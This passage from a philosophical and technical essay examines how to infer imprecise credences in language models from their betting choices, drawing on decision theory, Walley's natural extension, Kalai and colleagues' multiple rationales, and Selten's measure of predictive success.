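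One version of unanimity allows for instability. In Truman Bewley's theory, an agent keeps the status quo whenever its probability functions rank the options differently. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, adapt the theory to an experiment with no status quo by supposing that people randomize in such cases. The choices of an agent that does this vary inside its band but not outside it, as Mahtani expects.

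### Comparing bets on R and not-R

If an agent has a band for R, its other bets must fit that band. Every probability function that gives R the value *c* gives not-R the value 1 − *c*, so a band from 0.2 to 0.5 for R requires a band from 0.5 to 0.8 for not-R. An experimenter can estimate the first band from tickets on R and then test it with tickets on not-R. If the model reliably buys tickets on not-R at $0.65, a price inside the second band, where it should waver or refuse, the imprecise reading is wrong.

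Halevy and colleagues' experiment allows a rough version of this check in people. They asked 218 students to bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, the students reported what chance of winning would make a lottery equally good, as either one number or a range. If the ranges for the two bets mirror each other, their four endpoints average 0.5. In rounds where a student gave at least one range, 51 percent of the averages fell between 0.49 and 0.51. This is encouraging, but ranges can average 0.5 without mirroring each other, as when a student reports 0.4 to 0.6 for one shape and 0.3 to 0.7 for the other.

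The wording of the two questions needs particular care with language models. In the stock-forecast experiments in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, irrelevant details in a prompt could make a model's probabilities ten times as incoherent by the bettor's measure. Those forecasts were single numbers, so they don't test bands directly, but a stray detail in the question about not-R could easily keep its band from mirroring the band for R.

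### Comparing different bets on R

The stakes and the wording of a bet shouldn't affect the band either. A bet that gains *g* if R is true and loses *k* otherwise breaks even at a credence of *k*/(*g* + *k*). So a model that refuses the ticket at $0.40 should also refuse Elga's Bet B, assuming it still values every dollar equally.

Smolin and Wilder ran the closest existing test of this kind in AI systems, though they looked for a single credence instead of a band. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. In some questions, the model was to act if the probability exceeded a threshold. Others stated how much worse one error was than the other, or offered a bet. The researchers matched the numbers so that, for example, a threshold of 33 percent, a missed case counting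 twice as much as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1 odds should all lead to the same decision.

They then fitted their model of belief to two of these framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may still have the same underlying belief in every framing but translate it into numbers differently each time. If so, its bands could differ between framings even though its beliefs did not, and a failed check would be hard to interpret.

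To adapt this experiment to imprecise credences, researchers would find the prices at which a model wavers or refuses in one framing and check whether it does the same at equivalent prices in the others. Allowing separate bands for thresholds and for bets would defeat the check, because imprecision could then explain away differences between the framings.

### Adding evidence

More specific evidence should normally narrow the band. If a band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, evidence that is nine times as likely if R is true moves it to about 0.50 to 0.99, and a second, equally strong piece moves it to 0.90 to 0.999. A model that refused to buy at $0.75 before seeing this evidence should buy at that price afterwards. Conflicting evidence doesn't have this effect, since a second piece that was equally strong against R would restore the original band. Surprising evidence can widen a band. Evidence nine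 times as likely if R is true changes a band of 0.01 to 0.10 into one of 0.08 to 0.50, because it moves the credences from near-certainty that R is false toward the middle of the scale.

The stranger exception is dilation, in which learning the answer to a question widens the agent's band whichever answer it learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Someone takes a fair coin and a proposition X about which you know nothing. They paint over the heads and tails markings so you can't tell which side is which, then write whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They toss the coin, and it lands with X facing up. Your credence in heads was exactly 0.5 before you looked, and the puzzle is what it should be now.

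The coin shows X if X is true and it landed heads, or if X is false and it landed tails. If a function gives X the probability *x*, these cases have probabilities *x*/2 and (1 − *x*)/2. They sum to 1/2, so the probability of heads given that the coin shows X is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*. The band for heads is now the same as the band for X, 0 to 1. If the coin had shown not-X, each function would have given heads the probability 1 − *x*, and the band would again have been 0 to 1.

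White considers this a serious objection to imprecise credences. You know in advance that your credence in heads will spread out whichever side you see, so it seems odd to keep a precise credence until then. Defenders reply that each function in the set updates correctly and reaches a different value depending on which side shows. They also point out that what you learn about heads from the toss depends on how likely X is.

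Whoever is right, an interpreter can't use dilation to excuse every band that widens. Dilation happens when the relevance of the new evidence depends on something else the agent is uncertain about, so anyone who appeals to it should be able to say what that is and calculate the result. In White's example, a model that buys a ticket on heads at $0.45 before the toss should waver or refuse at that price after seeing the side marked X. If it keeps buying reliably, either it has no wide band for X or it doesn't update each function in the standard way.

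### Refusals that have nothing to do with credence

All of this assumes that a refusal reflects disagreement among probability functions, but language models refuse for many other reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the responses that did not comply. Of these, 70 percent cited harm, illegality or ethics, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the model's own rules, and only 1 percent cited a lack of ability or knowledge. Since the requests were chosen for being harmful, the figures don't show how often models refuse ordinary questions because they are uncertain. A stated reason may also differ from the real cause. But an interpreter who counted these refusals as evidence of wide bands would nearly always be wrong.

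Looking inside the model helps only partly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that models refuse because the answer is unknowable with similar requests that they refuse for safety reasons. In one template, the user asks how to find the phone number of someone who is either fictional, or real and entitled to privacy. Each request is paired with a control that has nearly the same wording but no reason for refusal, and the model answers the control.

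In the six models studied, refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety shifted internal activity in similar directions. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals only 58 to 63 percent of the time, not far above chance. Signals specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. A general sign that a model is about to refuse is therefore not enough to tell whether uncertainty is the cause.

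The matched controls are easier to apply to the ticket example. An experimenter could offer the same ticket on a fair coin. A model with a credence of 0.5 in heads should buy at $0.25, so if it refuses there too, the betting or the answer format is probably causing the refusals. Another control would replace a sensitive R with a harmless proposition with equally thin evidence.

Varying the price also helps, because a policy against gambling or an objection to the subject of R gives the model the same reason to refuse at $0.05 as at $0.45, whereas disagreement within a moderate band produces refusals only at middling prices. But the vacuous set also leads to refusals at every price, so responses to these ten prices cannot show whether a model that refuses every ticket is completely ignorant about R or simply does not bet.

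### Offering "Equal" and "Depends"

Many experiments force models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models with and without that requirement. They first asked the models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, using five wordings. They then gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one version, the model had to pick a side. In the other, it could also answer "Equal", meaning the two sides were equally good, or "Depends", meaning that the answer depended on the circumstances or that the model could not decide.

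When "Equal" and "Depends" were added as options, models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked a side, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers almost every time. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal" in about 70 percent of cases.

Allowing neutral answers also changed how well the models' stated values matched their choices. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to pick a side, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). When it could give neutral answers in the abstract comparisons but still had to pick a side in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because weak preferences had dropped out of its stated ranking. When models could be neutral in both, the correlation fell to around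 zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained to give a reliable ranking.

Forced choices can evidently make a model look more decided than it is. But the neutral answers are poor evidence of imprecise credences. The questions concern values, so a model could be certain of all the facts in a dilemma and still be unable to rank the two actions. "Equal" expresses indifference, which a single ranking allows, so a neutrality rate that includes it overstates how often a model cannot decide. "Depends" may be the right answer when someone asks whether privacy matters more than security without describing a situation. The experimenters removed nearly all randomness from the models' answers, so their results cannot show whether a model that answered "Depends" would have wavered when forced to choose.

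### Ranges that come from hedging

An agent that reports a range, even for a bet that concerns only facts, may have complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two options. It may give the range because it likes to hedge by mixing them. Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to separate hedging from an inability to compare. Giving a range was a way to choose a mixture, because if the computer drew a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside the range, the student received either the bet or the lottery, with equal probability.

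Suppose a student reports 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. At the top of the range, the student has turned down a lottery with a 55 percent chance of winning in favor of an even mixture of that lottery and a bet on the left shape, and has done the same for the right shape. Someone with complete preferences who likes hedging should find an even blend of these two mixtures at least as good as the lottery. Half of the blend is an equal chance of betting left or right, which wins 50 percent of the time whatever the shapes, and the other half is the 55 percent lottery. The blend therefore wins 52.5 percent of the time. Nobody who wants the prize would find that as good as 55 percent, so a taste for hedging cannot explain these answers.

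Students gave at least one range in 41 percent of rounds. In 57 percent of those rounds, their answers fit some complete preferences that favor hedging. In the other 43 percent, their answers fit no such preferences. Halevy and colleagues take this as evidence that the students could not rank the options. They consider the 43 percent a conservative estimate, because someone who cannot rank two options may still give answers that fit complete preferences.

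The students also judged which of two squares was larger, and which of two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. They picked the larger shape 58 percent of the time for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles, but they gave a range in 32 percent of rounds with the squares and 54 percent with the rectangles. Half of the answers for the squares put both bets at exactly 0.5, compared with 18 percent for the rectangles. An agent can thus be equally accurate on two tasks but indifferent between the options in one and unable to compare them in the other, so a language model's accuracy on a question is a poor guide to how wide its band should be.

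## Does choosing the smallest adequate set answer the charge?

One way to stop an interpreter from adding functions freely is to require the smallest adequate set, where a set is adequate if it fits the observed choices exactly or within a stated tolerance for error. The interpreter can then justify a larger set only if no smaller one fits those choices.

Choosing the smallest adequate set works for the model that buys the ticket on R at $0.65 and declines it at $0.35, if the model follows the permissive rule and we consider only convex sets. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so its band for a single proposition has no gaps. To permit both choices, the band must cover 0.35 to 0.65. That range is itself adequate, so it is the narrowest adequate band, and every other adequate band contains it.

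Without convexity, there is no smallest adequate set. The pair of functions 0.35 and 0.65 fits the choices, and so does the pair 0.2 and 0.8. Neither pair can lose a member and still fit, and neither contains the other. There is also no smallest band for an interpreter who doesn't accept a tie for best as a fit, because 0.34 to 0.66 fits, but so does the narrower band 0.349 to 0.651, and so on without end.

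Counting the functions in the set would not show how inconsistent a model's choices about a single ticket are, because two functions are enough for any record of such choices. A model that buys at $0.95 and declines at $0.05 needs no more functions than one that buys at $0.55 and declines at $0.45, although the first model's choices are far less consistent.

However we define "smallest", each of the 1,024 patterns of buying and not buying still fits either a single credence or some smallest band, so the proposal rules out none of them. The interpreter does gain a definite prediction about choices not yet observed. If the band is 0.35 to 0.65, the model should not buy at $0.75. If it does, the interpreter can extend the band to 0.75 and again have the smallest adequate set. The proposal answers the charge only if such an extension counts as a failed prediction.

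### Several smallest sets

With three possible states, there may be no unique smallest adequate set, even among convex sets. Suppose that exactly one of the propositions A, B and C is true, and that the model pays $0.50 for a $1 ticket on each. It spends $1.50 and is certain to get back $1. No single function fits all three purchases, because it would have to give each proposition at least 0.5. Each row of the table lists functions that, together with their weighted averages, form an adequate convex set.

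| Probabilities of A, B and C | Band for A | Band for B | Band for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | exactly 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

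None of these sets lies inside another, and no smaller convex set inside any of them fits all three purchases. An interpreter who wants the fewest functions will choose one of the first three rows but has no reason to prefer one of those three over the others. Each gives the model an exact credence in one proposition and wide bands for the other two, although the model treated all three propositions alike. An interpreter who wants the narrowest bands will choose the last row, which needs three functions.

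The choice of set affects what the interpreter should expect next. If the tickets cost $0.20, the set in the last row requires the model to buy all three. The set in the first row requires it to buy the ticket on A but lets it decline the tickets on B and C.

### Explaining choices with the fewest rankings

Economists have worked out a similar proposal for choice in general, using rankings of options in place of probability functions. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an agent who picks one option from every menu that can be made from N options. A single ranking explains all these choices exactly when removing unpicked options from a menu never changes the agent's pick.

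Luce and Raiffa's diner breaks this condition. The diner orders chicken when the only choices are chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is appealing because the diner may learn something about the quality of the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

A collection of rankings explains an agent's choices if, for each choice, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above the others on the menu. The permissive rule has the same form but is slightly stricter, because rankings can put the options in any order, whereas no probability function favors paying $1.05 for a ticket that returns at most $1. Enough rankings can explain any choices, so Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the smallest number that explains the agent's choices. The more rankings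 an agent needs, the less meaningful they consider the explanation.

With N options, N rankings are always enough, because each option can have a ranking that puts it first, and that ranking explains any choice of the option after the fact. In fact, N − 1 are enough. Take an option *b* that the agent does not pick from the full menu, and give every other option a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the agent picks something other than *b*, that option's ranking explains the choice. If the agent picks *b*, the menu must lack at least one other option, and the missing option's ranking puts *b* above everything else on the menu.

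A choice function is a complete list of what an agent picks from each menu. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls to zero. To see why, suppose N − 2 rankings are enough. We can rearrange them so that each has a different option at the top, which leaves two options that are never at the top. Call these *a* and *b*, where *a* is above *b* in no more than half of the rankings. Take any menu that includes *a*, *b* and the top option of every ranking that puts *a* above *b*. The agent can never pick *a* from this menu, because the top option beats *a* in each of those rankings and *b* beats *a* in all the others.

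With 20 options, there are at least 512 menus of this kind, and a random choice function would almost certainly pick *a* from at least one of them. Even after we allow for all the ways of selecting *a*, *b* and the top options, the proof implies that fewer than 0.2 percent of choice functions on 20 options need fewer than 19 rankings.

This result favors counting, because it means a low count is informative. If two rankings can explain an agent's choices among 20 options, those choices show a regularity that arbitrary choices would almost never produce.

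### When the fewest rankings miss the procedure

The fact that a few rankings can explain an agent's choices does not show that the agent actually uses them. The economist Daniel McFadden mentions that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine in a restaurant. Suppose the wines cost $20, $30, $40 and $50, and a diner always orders the second-cheapest on the list. Two rankings explain every choice. From best to worst, one is $30, $20, $50, $40 and the other is $40, $50, $20, $30. Neither has anything to do with the diner's likely reason, which is that the cheapest wine might be undrinkable.

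Kalai and colleagues prove that, with N options, always choosing the second best takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up. That makes 3 rankings for 8 wines and 10 for 1,000, although the diner follows the same simple rule in both cases.

The results are worse for a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, though the proof covers only menus with an odd number of candidates. With N candidates, the voter needs more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. That is more than 40 and at most 91 for 100 candidates, and more than 9,400 for 10,000. By this count, the voter looks almost as irregular as an agent whose choices have no pattern. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation has two opposed rankings, which the voter balances in every choice, but their rule allows only one ranking to explain each choice. If a language model had learned to avoid extreme answers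 by taking the middle option of any list, the same method would assign it nearly as many rankings as options.

The smallest adequate set can also contain fewer rankings than the agent has motives. An agent might pick the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise pick the one that best serves its own interests. This agent has two motives, but a single ranking explains its choices. That ranking puts the sufficiently moral options first, from most to least moral, and orders the rest by self-interest.

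Kalai and colleagues admit that their approach is crude. They note that the explanation of Luce and Raiffa's diner appeals to us partly because we can easily say when each ranking applies. They recommend counting rankings mainly when we know nothing about an agent except its choices. Someone who knows what the options mean should use that knowledge, even if a few rankings would fit the choices.

### Later objections

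Kopylov's *Minimal Rationalizations* (2019) raises three problems with this approach. It does not say when each ranking applies, so it is unclear what we can learn about the agent from each one. There is always more than one smallest collection, unless one ranking is enough or the collection is two exactly opposite rankings. The smallest collection is also hard to find. Kopylov cites a study by Crawford and Pendakur that explained 500 household decisions about buying milk with five rankings, but had to estimate upper and lower bounds on the number of rankings needed by putting the data in random orders.

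*On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) proves that finding the fewest rankings is NP-complete if the observed menus can be any collection. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The problem is much easier when the agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, but experimenters seldom have such complete data. This difficulty doesn't arise for a single ticket, because an interpreter can read the smallest band directly off the highest price the model paid and the lowest price it turned down.

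A more basic complaint, made by Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, is that the approach is non-testable because every choice function fits some collection of rankings. They study a stricter version for agents that may select several options from a menu. The agent must select an option if, and only if, at least one of its criteria ranks nothing on the menu above that option. Every criterion then affects what the agent selects, so an interpreter cannot add one merely to explain an odd choice. This version rules out an agent that selects an option from a menu but rejects it when other options are removed.

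Kopylov uses a similar requirement for rankings and gets better results about uniqueness. In at least 95 percent of cases where two rankings explain an agent's selections, no other pair does. Kopylov also shows how to apply the method to repeated choices by counting an option as selected if the agent picks it more often than some threshold.

We can apply this requirement to probability functions and repeated samples from a language model. If the model always buys at $0.65 and always declines at $0.35, no set of functions meets the requirement. To explain buying at $0.65, a set needs a function that gives R a probability of at least 0.65. That function also favors buying at $0.35, so the model should sometimes buy at that price, but it never does. Like Mahtani's claim that imprecise agents bet unstably, the requirement means that each added function implies behavior the model may not show.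 It does more to answer the charge than minimality, which only requires the interpreter to stop adding functions once everything fits.

### One slip at $0.95

Choosing the smallest set does not prevent overfitting, or treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. Suppose an experimenter offers the ticket 100 times at each of the ten prices. The model buys every time at $0.45 and below and declines every time at $0.55 and above, except for one purchase at $0.95. Without that purchase, a single credence of 0.5 would fit all 1,000 choices.

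With the slip included, the smallest adequate band under the permissive rule runs from 0.55 to 0.95. The band doesn't include 0.5, because a function at 0.55 already explains the declines at $0.55 as a tie. It also permits the model to buy at $0.65, $0.75 and $0.85, where it declined 300 times out of 300. Under the unanimity rule, the slip instead rules out every set.

The natural remedy is to let the interpreter discard some choices as errors. Economists often use the Houtman-Maks count, the fewest choices one must discard for the rest to fit. Here the count is 1, because a single credence fits once one choice is discarded. A messier record shows the tradeoff between discarding choices and widening the band. In it, the model makes one choice at each price, buying at $0.05, $0.15, $0.25, $0.45, $0.65 and $0.95, and declining at $0.35, $0.55, $0.75 and $0.85.

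| Choices discarded | Narrowest band that fits the rest | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.60 |
| One ($0.95) | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Two ($0.95, and either $0.35 or $0.65) | 0.55 to 0.65, or 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Three | a single credence | 0 |

The smallest adequate set depends on how much narrower the band must get to justify calling one more choice an error, which the interpreter has to decide. An interpreter who requires a reduction of 0.25 will discard only the purchase at $0.95, while one who requires only 0.05 will discard three choices and conclude that the model has a precise credence and makes mistakes. Anyone who sets this tolerance after seeing the record can pick whichever description they like. Even with the tolerance fixed, discarding three choices doesn't determine the credence, because values near 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 each fit seven of the ten choices.

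### Keeping the largest set instead

Walley's theory of imprecise probability follows nearly the opposite principle. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates it with Jack, a game show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. The first prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. The second pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Jack is willing to pay up to €5,000 for the first and up to €4,000 for the second. These commitments exclude some probability functions, such as any that makes black more probable than green, because the first prize would then be worth less than €5,000 on average.

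Walley's method, called natural extension, keeps every function that the commitments do not exclude and uses them to calculate what Jack should pay for other gambles. Suppose a third prize pays €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black. If Jack buys it for €2,800, he loses €800 on green and gains €200 on red and €1,200 on black. He is already willing to buy a fifth of the second prize for a fifth of €4,000, which would lose €800 on green and gain €200 on red and €1,000 on black. He should therefore be willing to pay €2,800 for the third prize, but his commitments do not require him to pay more.

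The result is the least committal description that fits what Jack has agreed to. Each new commitment can only remove functions from the set, whereas under the permissive rule a new choice can force an interpreter to add some.

The two principles give different bands for the same bets. The earlier model followed the unanimity rule, bought at $0.25, refused to answer at $0.45 and $0.55, and declined at $0.75. The smallest adequate band is 0.45 to 0.55. If the model would also sell the ticket for $0.75, natural extension gives the band 0.25 to 0.75, because a refusal to answer commits the model to nothing. With the smaller band, the model must buy at $0.35. With the larger one, it should refuse to answer, but only if the band describes all its dispositions to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Walley considers most such probability models incomplete descriptions. If the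 larger band is incomplete, it implies nothing about what the model will do at $0.35. The smaller band is the bolder hypothesis, because a single offer at $0.35 could refute it.

Natural extension cannot explain away inconsistent choices, because it needs commitments that at least one probability function can satisfy. If Jack offers €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, he pays €10,500 for prizes worth at most €10,000 together. No function is compatible with both offers, and the formula for natural extension then gives every gamble an infinite price. The same happens if a model buys the ticket at $0.65 and sells it at $0.35. Natural extension can correct milder mistakes. If Jack refuses to sell the second prize for less than €6,000, natural extension lowers his minimum to €5,000, because his offer for the first prize already commits him to something worse than selling at that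 price. So the charge does not apply to natural extension, but an interpreter cannot use it when the data contain a sure loss.

### Keeping only the best-fitting functions

A third principle comes from a form of interpretationism. On this view, an agent's state of mind consists of all the pairs of probability and utility functions that make the best overall sense of how it is disposed to behave. If several probability functions do equally well, the agent's credences are imprecise. Each function has to account for the agent's behavior as a whole, so an interpreter cannot add one just because it fits a single odd choice.

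In the example with 1,000 choices, every credence from 0.45 to 0.55 fits all but one choice, and no credence fits them all. If we measure fit by counting choices, the slip at $0.95 therefore has no effect on the set. The set is this wide because there were no offers at prices between $0.45 and $0.55, and such offers could narrow it.

This view needs a measure of what makes the best sense of behavior, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose we keep the utilities fixed for the model that buys at $0.65 and declines at $0.35, and measure fit by the number of choices a credence fits. A credence of 0.35 or less fits the decline, a credence of 0.65 or more fits the purchase, and anything in between fits neither. The best-fitting functions are then all those outside the smallest band or at its endpoints.

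If we instead add up the expected loss from each choice, a model with a credence of 0.5 loses $0.15 by buying at $0.65 and $0.15 by declining at $0.35. The total is $0.30 for every credence from 0.35 to 0.65 and more for any other, so the best-fitting functions are exactly those in the smallest band. The data and the principle are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from how we score mistakes.

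On either measure, the set does not make the inconsistency reasonable, because at least one of the two choices is still a mistake under every function in it. Imprecision here means that several precise accounts of the model fit its behavior equally well, but none fits perfectly.

### Can simplicity choose an interpretation?

One reason to prefer small sets is that they seem simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related argument about the choice of model. A model of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus, and similarly, we may need sets of probability functions but not sets of such sets. This argument is explicitly pragmatic. It gives us a reason to keep models manageable, but no reason to think that a system's beliefs are as narrow as the smallest set that fits.

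A stronger claim would be that the simplest interpretation is probably the true one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue against a similar claim about people's preferences. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. They ask whether simplicity can rule out the strange pairs, and measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

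They describe three absurd pairs that fit any behavior:

- The person values nothing, and the planner ignores values and produces the observed behavior anyway.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate value.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate value.

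Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it. These three pairs contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether people want what they seem to want or the opposite.

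Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a sensible account of a person would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The absurd pairs still do well if the measure of simplicity counts running time as well as length, or if only the planner or only the reward function has to be simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes these three pairs, but not new ones that combine them.

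The argument carries over to imprecise credences if the linking rule replaces the planner, and the representor and utilities replace the reward function. Under an absurd linking rule, the model ignores its representor and follows a list of the choices it actually makes, so any set of probability functions fits its behavior. A smaller set can also take more words to describe. "Every probability function" is a shorter description than "every function that gives R between 0.35 and 0.65", but it picks out a larger set.

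Comparing the lengths of full descriptions partly answers this last point. The vacuous set with the permissive rule does not reproduce the model's choices, so a full description must also list which permitted choice the model made each time. With 100 offers at each of the ten prices, the vacuous set leaves 1,000 choices to list. The band 0.35 to 0.65, if it fits, leaves 400, which easily makes up for the added length of stating its endpoints. Length can therefore favor a narrower set once the linking rule is fixed, but the rule itself needs some other justification.

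Critics have replied that the original argument would apply equally to physics, where simplicity seems to be a good guide. We could split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally absurd ways, for example by making the law a list of everything that happens. A possible answer is that physics really does have laws and initial conditions, whereas people may have nothing in their heads that corresponds to a reward function. The simplest way to predict their behavior might then involve neither planners nor rewards, and the simplest planner-reward pair would be artificial. The same could be true of credences in a language model. The critics are right that the case is incomplete, since the claim that sensible accounts are longer is only a conjecture. But even if the conjecture is false, the absurd accounts are nearly as short as the best one, so simplicity would favor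 the sensible account only slightly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply them. The ticket example assumes that the model values every dollar equally and follows one linking rule throughout. Without assumptions like these, "smallest adequate set" has no clear meaning.

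With the right assumptions, irrational behavior can reveal a lot. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some cases an irrational agent's behavior reveals its rewards completely, while a perfectly rational agent's behavior reveals nothing about them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that discount future rewards in ways often attributed to people, such as caring disproportionately about the near future. They show, however, that even when we know an agent is of this kind, its behavior generally reveals too little about its rewards to identify what would be best for it to do.

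Evidence from inside the agent could help where simplicity does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she might want him to win and think his cards are better because of how he is playing. Her call fits both accounts. Reading the procedure she follows could show whether she calls because her hand is probably stronger or because Bob's is, but only if we know what the variables in it stand for. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, but they would still have to show which of those numbers, if any, represent a probability of R.

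## How can one tell whether the set predicts anything?

Even after an interpreter has fixed the model's utilities, a linking rule and a way of choosing the representor, the resulting set may fit the model's choices only because it rules out so little. Any theory that predicts a range of outcomes runs this risk. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal, who discuss such theories in game theory, point out that imprecise predictions are easier to get right, so we should judge them by their precision as well as their error rate.

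### Hit rate minus area

*Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (Selten, 1989) analyzes a score for any theory that picks out some of the possible outcomes and predicts that the actual outcome will be one of them. The score is the theory's hit rate, which is the share of observed cases it fits, minus its area, which is the share of all possible cases it would fit. A theory scores close to 1 if it fits every observed case and almost no other possible case, and 0 if it fits every possible case.

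In the ticket example, we can treat the model's ten choices about one proposition as a case. There are 1,024 possible patterns of buying and declining, and single credences account for 11 of them. If the interpreter may use any band that covers at most four adjacent prices, we can count the patterns this allows from the lowest price the model declined and the highest price it paid. If every price it paid was below every price it declined, the pattern is one of the 11. Otherwise, the band must cover every price from the lowest one declined to the highest one paid.

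These two prices can be adjacent in nine ways, and each fixes the model's other choices, which gives 9 patterns. They can have one price between them in eight ways, and the model may choose either way at that price, which gives 8 × 2 = 16. They can have two prices between them in seven ways, and the model may choose either way at each, which gives 7 × 4 = 28. The total is 11 + 9 + 16 + 28 = 64 patterns, or 6.25 percent of the 1,024.

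The same method gives 512 patterns for bands that cover up to eight prices. The hit rates in this table are invented.

| What the interpreter may use | Patterns allowed | Area | Hit rate (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single credence | 11 | 1.1% | 40% | 0.39 |
| Any band covering up to four prices | 64 | 6.25% | 70% | 0.64 |
| Any band covering up to eight prices | 512 | 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
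| The vacuous set | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The vacuous set scores zero whatever the model does. Bands of up to four prices score highest here because they fit many more cases than single credences while allowing few extra patterns. To make up for its larger area, the four-price band has to fit at least 5.2 percentage points more of the cases than single credences do. If single credences had fitted 65 percent of cases, they would have scored very slightly higher than the band.

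Selten also asks which set of outcomes has the highest expected score. In our example, allowing one more pattern raises the area by 1/1,024 and the hit rate by that pattern's frequency. The score therefore rises only if the pattern occurs more often than once in 1,024 cases, the rate expected if the model tossed a fair coin at every price.

Two other scores from the same literature work badly for extreme theories. One divides the hit rate by the area. A theory that allows a single pattern and fits only 5 percent of cases would score 51, higher than the single credences in the table, which score 37. The other divides Selten's score by 1 minus the area, the highest value it could reach for a theory of that size. A theory that allows every pattern except one then gets the maximum score of 1 if the missing pattern never occurs, even though it predicts almost nothing and its hit rate minus its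 area is about 0.001. Selten proves that some plausible requirements on how a score depends on hit rate and area lead to hit rate minus area, or to a rescaled version of it.

The area also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. The band 0.35 to 0.65, chosen in advance, allows only 16 of the 1,024 possible patterns at ten prices. If the experimenter offers the ticket only at the four prices from $0.35 to $0.65, the same band allows all 16 possible patterns and so scores zero. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* applies the measure to theories of decision making under risk, using an experiment whose questions were meant to separate those theories as sharply as possible.

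Under the unanimity rule, all the bands together allow only 66 of the 59,049 patterns of buying, declining and refusing. That is an area of about 0.1 percent, so the score is almost the same as the hit rate.

### Beating a coin is easy

For complicated choices, economists usually estimate the area by simulating people who choose at random and counting how many fit the theory, a method they trace to a 1987 paper by Bronars. A good score shows that the theory fits real choices better than it would fit random ones. This is a weak test for a language model, because hardly anyone thinks a model chooses at random when offered a $1 ticket for five cents.

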